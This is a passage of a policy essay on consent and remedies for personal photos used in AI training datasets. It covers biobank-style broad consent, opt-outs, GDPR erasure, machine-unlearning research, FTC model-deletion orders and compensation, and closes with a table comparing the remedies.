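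Medical researchers faced this problem earlier. A biobank stores health records and samples such as blood for studies that nobody has yet designed. UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010 and asked them for broad consent, which covers health-related research in general rather than a named study. Participants can withdraw, and researchers, including those at companies, must apply for access.

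Mats Hansson and colleagues defended broad consent in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2006, arguing that it is valid if the biobank handles personal information safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics board approves each new study. Donors do not know what the studies will be, but they know what kind of purpose the studies will serve and who will check them. The bioethicist Bjørn Hofmann objected that broad consent dilutes the idea of informed consent, because people cannot weigh risks they have not been told about.

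Hofmann's objection would be decisive if donors were agreeing to each study, but it is weaker if they are agreeing to let an institution they trust make some decisions within limits they understand, as people do when they appoint a trustee. That agreement lasts only as long as the institution keeps to those limits. In 2023 *The Observer* reported that UK Biobank had given insurance-sector companies access to its data, despite early assurances about insurers. UK Biobank replied that the assurances concerned identifiable information about individuals, and that it had shared data only for health research. If participants had understood the assurances more broadly, the sharing went beyond what they had consented to.

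Photobucket's 2024 licence was broad in a different way. The company did not name a public purpose that the training had to serve, and no independent board would review each buyer. The licence also covered later uses of whatever the buyers made, leaving people to accept consequences that even Photobucket could not list. Unlike biobank donors, most former users had not signed up to support research.

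A photo archive could ask users whether researchers may use their pictures to test medical or safety software. It could exclude face search and sexual images, appoint people outside the company to approve each project, and write to users when it wants to use their pictures for anything else. Some users would agree, and their consent would be meaningful even though they did not know the details of future projects.

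Biobanks generally accept a donor's consent alone, even though the donor's DNA also reveals something about siblings and children who never signed a form. This is a weak precedent for accepting Ana's consent alone, because a biobank can remove names before researchers see the data, and a relative's genes appear only indirectly in the donor's sample. Ana's picture shows Ben's whole face, and the caption names him.

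### Whether asking can work

Solove has argued since 2013 that privacy law relies too heavily on consent. People rarely read or understand what they agree to, and even if they did, they would not have time to manage their privacy with hundreds of companies. Harm often comes from combining pieces of information, so a person can make a sensible decision about each piece and still be harmed. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he concluded that most privacy consent is partly a fiction. He proposed that consent should give companies only a limited licence to use personal data, and that companies should have duties to be loyal and to avoid unreasonable risk regardless of what people agreed to.

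His argument applies well to the broad licence and to Photobucket's deadline. But companies could misuse it to claim that, because meaningful consent is impossible, they need not ask anyone.

Sony's AI research division has shown that an image dataset can be built with people's consent, at least on a small scale. In November 2025, Alice Xiang and colleagues published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark in *Nature*. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas, for testing whether software that analyses pictures of people works equally well for different groups. The participants were adults who gave informed consent and can withdraw it, and Sony required its suppliers to pay them at least the local minimum wage. Because the team recruited people deliberately, it could also include groups that scraped collections tend to underrepresent.

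The participants were in a far better position to consent than Ana was. They dealt with one project, had a clear reason to read the form, and knew that researchers would use their pictures to test AI. Most of Solove's objections have little force when someone makes a single, well-explained decision.

Collecting images with consent is difficult at the scale used to train image generators. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) studied a version of Stable Diffusion trained on 160 million images. To collect that many at about five images per person, as in Sony's collection, a developer would need about 31 million participants. If commissioning and checking each image cost $10, the total would be $1.6 billion. A few of the largest companies could pay that, but universities and small firms could not.

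The comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty of getting consent, though, because a developer does not need a signed form for every image. Most pictures of beaches, chairs and dogs show nobody recognisable, so the developer could seek consent from the people depicted only when they are identifiable. It could buy some pictures of identifiable people from agencies that hold signed releases. The resulting model might be worse at drawing people, and developers have published little evidence about how much worse.

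Face recognition is easier to judge. A developer can train and test it on paid volunteers, as Sony's project suggests, but a search index limited to people who agreed to be in it could not cover the general public, because most people have nothing to gain from making themselves easier for strangers to identify.

Some of the Sony team's pictures also included passers-by, who had not signed anything and would have been impractical to trace. The team used an image generator to paint over them.

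## What deletion, opt-outs and compensation can repair

The Sony team could paint over the passers-by because nobody else had the pictures yet. By the time people discover an old photo in a dataset, strangers usually have copies, and some may have trained models on them. Ana can still delete her album, Ben can demand erasure, a regulator can order a company to destroy a model, and a court can award money, but most of these remedies require someone other than the person harmed to act.

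### Deleting the post and opting out of a dataset

Ana can delete her album without asking anyone. Deleting it keeps the pictures from future crawlers and dataset users, and from a stranger who would save one from her page to make a fake. But Ben has to persuade Ana to delete it, and neither of them controls reposts on other sites. Ana would be wise to save a dated copy of the page first, because she may later have to prove that the photo was there and what the caption said.

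To get out of the dataset itself, she needs an opt-out tool. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool's table, works with Spawning AI, a tool that lets people search for their material and have it removed. Hong and colleagues doubt that this is meaningful consent, because people must first know that their information is there and then find it. To use the tool, Ben would have to guess that Ana had typed his name into a caption in 2009.

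Removing the entry changes only the table that Hugging Face distributes from then on. Earlier users already have the pictures on their computers, and nothing requires them to check the table again. Users downloaded the DataComp datasets half a million times in October 2024 alone. Some may have made new datasets from the files, as researchers did with MS-Celeb-1M.

Distributing addresses instead of image files would let the download script check a current list of objections each time someone ran it, which would protect people from every later user. Two teams that downloaded the collection a year apart would then train on slightly different pictures. Dead links already have that effect, so this is a weak reason to refuse the check.

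### Legal erasure requests

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand that an organisation delete their personal data, for instance if it used the data unlawfully. The organisation normally has a month to respond. The right belongs to the person the data is about, so Ben can use it without Ana's help, against both her photo site and a scraper. The exceptions include some for research and freedom of expression.

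To get his data erased, Ben has to know whom to ask. An organisation that erases his data must also tell those it passed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A dataset maker with thousands of unknown users would probably rely on that exception.

A developer may also be unable to tell which pictures show Ben. To find them, it would need a photo of him and would have to run face recognition over the whole collection. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that such searches are expensive and make mistakes. It also raises the question of which pictures a request should cover, since a person may appear alone, in a family group or in the background. For a training set, it seems right to cover all of these, because nobody else in a family photo needs it to stay there.

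A face search company that wants to keep Ben out of its results must store something that lets it recognise him in new photos, so honouring his opt-out means keeping data about his face.

California's general privacy law gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, which can be extended to 90. But the right covers only information that the business collected from the person making the request, so it doesn't apply to a scraper that copied someone's photo from another person's page.

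Whether erasure rights extend to trained models is unsettled. Bogen and colleagues note that computer scientists often assume they do, and consider it extreme to delete a whole model because one person asks. The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion on AI models gives a partial answer. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. A model that had memorised Ben's face would fail that test, and he would have a good argument for erasure. If the model kept no recoverable trace of him, he could still demand that the developer delete the image file.

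### What machine unlearning does

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular training examples from a finished model. The standard of comparison is a model trained again from the beginning without those examples. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the usual definition. Let D be the whole training set, S the photos to forget, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same photos give different weights, and the definition therefore compares probabilities. For every set R of possible models:

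Pr[A(D without S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures are equally likely to produce any given model, so nobody could tell from the weights whether the developer had unlearned the photos or retrained without them. Larger values allow the probabilities to differ more.

Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular training examples and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept. Privacy requests usually concern untraining. If a developer untrained Ana's beach photo, the model would still draw children on beaches, because it learned that from millions of other pictures. It would also keep whatever it had learned from a reposted copy that nobody had included in the request.

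Developers can remove a photo without retraining the whole model if they divide the training data into portions, train a separate part of the model on each, and retrain only the part trained on that photo. They must plan this before the original training, and Bogen and colleagues say it can't be added to an existing model. Other methods adjust the finished weights and come with a mathematical guarantee, but researchers developed nearly all of them for models that sort things into categories, not for generative models.

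Most of what researchers call unlearning in image generators only makes certain outputs less likely. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that, in language models, changing a model's behaviour is "not equivalent" to removing the influence of specified data. For a large generator trained in the ordinary way, retraining without the photo is the only sure way to remove its influence.

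Retraining a model for each deletion request would be extremely expensive. Bogen and colleagues mention that developers could handle requests in batches. Developers regularly replace their models anyway, so they could leave all the photos in a batch out of the next model. The old model would stay in use until then, and if the developer had published its weights, users could keep it indefinitely.

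Even retraining a model without certain pictures doesn't guarantee that it won't produce similar ones. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include people's snapshots of him from places like Disney World. Similarly, a model might still produce recognisable images of a person with many photos online if the developer removed only some of them before retraining.

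### What tests of unlearning have found

In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that disable the few weights thought to trigger a memorised image. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, the only model with a large public list of captions known to make it reproduce training images. Given such captions, the original model reproduced 98 per cent of the images almost exactly. One method cut this to 20 per cent and the other to zero.

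Without changing the weights, the team then searched for a different input that would bring each picture back. They started from the model's numerical version of a caption and adjusted it in 50 small steps. This recovered 99 per cent of the images after the first method and 72 per cent after the second. The same search recovered almost none of the images that the model had not memorised, so the two methods had hidden the pictures without removing them.

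Each step of this search uses the original picture as its target, so a stranger couldn't use it to obtain a photo they had never seen. It is more useful to an auditor checking a developer's claim to have removed a photo. Kowalczuk and colleagues also found a more reliable repair, which repeatedly searches for inputs that reproduce a memorised image and adjusts the whole model to resist them. A developer can apply it only to images it knows the model has memorised.

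*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) compared five methods for erasing whole concepts, testing them on 206 concepts, including 50 celebrities. The best method blocked an erased object 98.6 per cent of the time when the prompt named it, but only 70.5 per cent of the time when the prompt used a long description that avoided the name.

Results for celebrities were better. Three methods blocked the person's likeness in 97 to 99.7 per cent of attempts to generate it by name, and the other two in 71 and 22 per cent. Descriptions rarely produced the right celebrity, even in the original model. The benchmark included no private individuals. Erasing a name does little to help someone like Ben, because a model probably can't draw him by name anyway. Some methods also had side effects, such as making motorbikes harder to draw after bicycles were erased, or making pictures of an unspecified person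 look more male and white.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues asked whether changing a model's internal signals while it generated an image would bring back an erased concept. They tested 13 concepts and six erasure methods. Nudity reappeared in 48 to 77 per cent of the test images for the five methods they could check. Most artistic styles and copyrighted characters came back much less often. The team took the signals from the original model so, as they acknowledge, they may have put some of the information back themselves. None of the concepts they tested was a real person.

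The nudity result is relevant to fakes because developers may erase nudity from a model to stop users from making them. Anyone with the edited model, the original and enough skill may be able to undo the erasure. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes a more modest method, which leaves any memorised images in the model and steers it away from them each time it makes a picture. A company can do this on its own website, but Kowalczuk and colleagues point out that people who run a model on their own computers can easily turn such protections off.

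### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can avoid these technical problems by making a company destroy the whole model. The FTC did this in 2021 in a case against Everalbum, which made the photo storage app Ever. Users had uploaded the photos themselves, so the case did not involve scraping. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had turned on face recognition without asking, except for users in three US states and the EU, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The final order required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos.

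The FTC had ordered the British firm Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms in 2019, but that company was already bankrupt. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum order an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology. Google had paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion in earlier privacy settlements, and both had kept their algorithms. Another commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, argued that companies should not profit from an algorithm built on illegally collected data. She said the FTC could order deletion under its power to order relief that fits the violation, the law firm Mintz (2024) reports. Cambridge Analytica never answered the FTC's complaint and Everalbum settled, so no court tested that view in either case.

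Similar orders followed under Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for shoplifters, agreed to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them.

The FTC has since become more reluctant to order deletion. On 30 March 2026, the day it announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms "the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained open. Neither the OkCupid settlement nor a $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney required any deletion (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). Clarifai deleted its OkCupid photos and the models trained on them without an FTC order, but according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, nobody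 knows whether derived models survive elsewhere.

The FTC still orders companies to delete data. It did so in a case against the robot toy maker Apitor, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In June 2026 it ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach affecting 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026). Neither account mentions models. Model deletion remains available in principle, but the FTC's recent privacy cases suggest that companies have less reason to fear it than they did in 2023.

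*No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that if a company has to delete only the source files after its model is finished, it keeps most of what it gained by breaking the law, which gives others a reason to do the same. The argument for deleting the model too is strong when a company lied to obtain the photos. But deleting a model may hurt a company less than it seems. Everalbum had closed its Ever app and renamed itself Paravision by the time the FTC announced the case, and a spokesperson said that its latest face recognition model used none of the app's photos.

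Deleting a model can also be excessive. A generator trained on 160 million lawfully collected images and three unlawful ones should not have to be deleted, particularly if hospitals or small firms have built products on it. A sensible regulator would consider how much of the training data was unlawful, whether the company deceived anyone, and whether it could retrain, since a large company might replace its model in a few months but a start-up might not survive.

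European law has no automatic rule that a model trained on unlawfully obtained data is itself unlawful. The European Data Protection Board's opinion distinguishes three situations:

- If the developer keeps using a model that contains personal data, the regulator decides case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful.
- If another company deploys such a model, it should have made appropriate checks on how the developer obtained the data.
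- If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, and the original breach does not affect that use.

Regulators can order a developer to delete a dataset or a model where this is proportionate. But the rule on anonymous models leaves part of the incentive that *No Retroactive Cure* criticises, because a developer could scrape unlawfully, pay a fine for the collection, and keep a model that reveals nobody's data.

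### What money can repair

Compensation can pay for moving house, legal help or replacing a stolen identity document. It doesn't remove a person's face from an index, but a large enough award may persuade other companies to ask permission before using people's photos.

Illinois residents have received the clearest payments. Facebook settled a case over face tagging for $650 million, and people who claimed got nearly $400 each. Google paid $100 million over face grouping in Google Photos, or about $95 per claimant. That settlement covered any Illinois resident who appeared in a picture there, with or without an account, so someone like Ben could have claimed. A $95 payment is more than 2,000 times the 2 to 4 cents Freepik charged to license an image, so damages on this scale would change a developer's calculations. The Clearview settlement, which the appeals court rejected, might have paid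 most Americans a few cents.

Ever's users also sued, and the law firm Weil reports that their class action against Paravision under the Illinois biometric law settled in February 2021. Weil describes the photos as scraped, but the company had received them from its own users. The FTC's order didn't require Everalbum to pay users anything.

German courts are more willing than American federal courts to treat lost control of personal data as an injury. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that this loss can itself be damage that deserves compensation, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. The case arose after scrapers collected data on some 533 million Facebook users, mainly by matching phone numbers to profiles. Claimants must still show that a company broke the GDPR.

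Authors have done better through copyright. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but not its models. Ana is unlikely to get anything similar for her holiday pictures, because American copyright law generally allows fixed damages only for works registered in time.

### Measures earlier in the chain

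All of these remedies depend on someone finding out about a copy. Hong and colleagues argue for acting on the dataset rather than on each model, which would take far more work because one dataset can supply a great many models. There are also ways to act before anyone compiles a dataset.

**Limits on bulk access.** Platforms can watch for bots, slow down suspicious accounts or require a login to view pages, as X has done. Solove and Hartzog argue in *The Great Scrape* that a platform's duty to keep personal data secure should include protecting it from scrapers, since a privacy policy means little if any outsider can take the data. Ireland's regulator took a similar view when it fined Meta €265 million in 2022 over the same scraping that led to the German ruling. Such limits would make a new face index harder to build, but they wouldn't stop a classmate from saving one photo by hand or a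 company like OkCupid from giving photos away.

A duty to block bulk copying would also burden people who scrape for good reasons. Solove and Hartzog warn of an internet of "walled gardens" in which journalists and researchers can't examine large companies. Small developers might also have to buy data they used to collect for free. The duty would therefore work better alongside a duty to give vetted researchers access.

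**Duties on data brokers.** California's Delete Act of 2023 lets residents send one deletion request to every registered data broker (a business that sells personal information about people it has no direct relationship with). The state opened the system to residents in January 2026. Since August, brokers have had to check it at least every 45 days, delete matching records, and keep deleting new ones. The act closes the gap in California's general law by covering data that a broker got from someone else.

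It works much better for a dealer in dating profiles than for a photo dataset, because requests identify people by details such as name, date of birth, email address and phone number, and a picture without them would not match. California's exemption for public information also covers much of what scrapers collect, though not faceprints made without a person's knowledge. Ben could use it only if he lived in California, and a broker that hadn't registered would never receive his request.

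According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the FTC went further in May 2026, when it finalised a settlement that bars the broker Kochava from selling sensitive location data unless people consent and the data is used to provide a service they asked for. A similar rule for faceprints would protect people who had never heard of the broker. But the Kochava settlement covers only one company and followed a dispute of nearly four years.

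**Privacy law for scraped data.** Solove and Hartzog's proposed public-interest test would make a scraper justify its plans before it copied anything. Of all these measures, it would require the least effort from Ana, Ben and his child, who would not have to discover a copy or send a request. It would not recall existing copies, and a regulator in one country would have trouble enforcing it abroad, as the Clearview cases show.

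The paperwork would burden universities and small firms, whereas a large company can employ lawyers to write a justification. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by exempting researchers who delete their pictures afterwards and by accepting simple precautions in place of long assessments.

CommonPool's makers found that models trained on pictures with blurred faces performed about as well on their tests as models trained on the originals. But the blurring was optional, and Hong and colleagues point out that the face positions published for the blurring also help anyone who wants to extract the faces. CommonPool's makers could have blurred more thoroughly and made blurring compulsory in their script, but someone could still have written another script without it.

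### The remedies compared

Fakes need a separate remedy because someone can make one from a photo that was never scraped. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. It doesn't cover humiliating fakes that aren't sexual.

| Remedy | Who must act | Identification | Inference | Reproduction by a model | Fabrication |
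|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the post | Poster | Prevents new copies | Prevents new copies | Helps only before training | Removes one source |
| Dataset opt-out | Anyone who finds the entry | Later downloads only | Later downloads only | Later models only | Very little |
| Legal erasure | Depicted person, then each holder | Strong against a known holder who complies | Strong against a known holder who complies | Unsettled | Removes that holder's copy |
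| Unlearning | Developer | None | None | Partial; certain only with retraining | Little if the user supplies the photo |
| Model deletion | Regulator and developer | Removes a tool but not the photos | Removes a tool but not the photos | Complete, except for published copies | Removes one of many tools |
| Money | Court and defendant | Pays for losses | Pays for losses | Pays for losses | Pays for losses |
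| Takedown of fakes | Victim and platform | None | None | Intimate images only | Intimate images only |
| Limits on bulk access | Platform | Makes new indexes harder | Reduces new copies | Reduces new copies | Little; one saved photo is enough |
| Broker deletion | Resident and registered brokers | Records with contact details | Records with contact details | None | Very little |
| Public-interest test for scraping | Legislators and regulators | Strong against new indexes | Moderate | Moderate for new models | Little |
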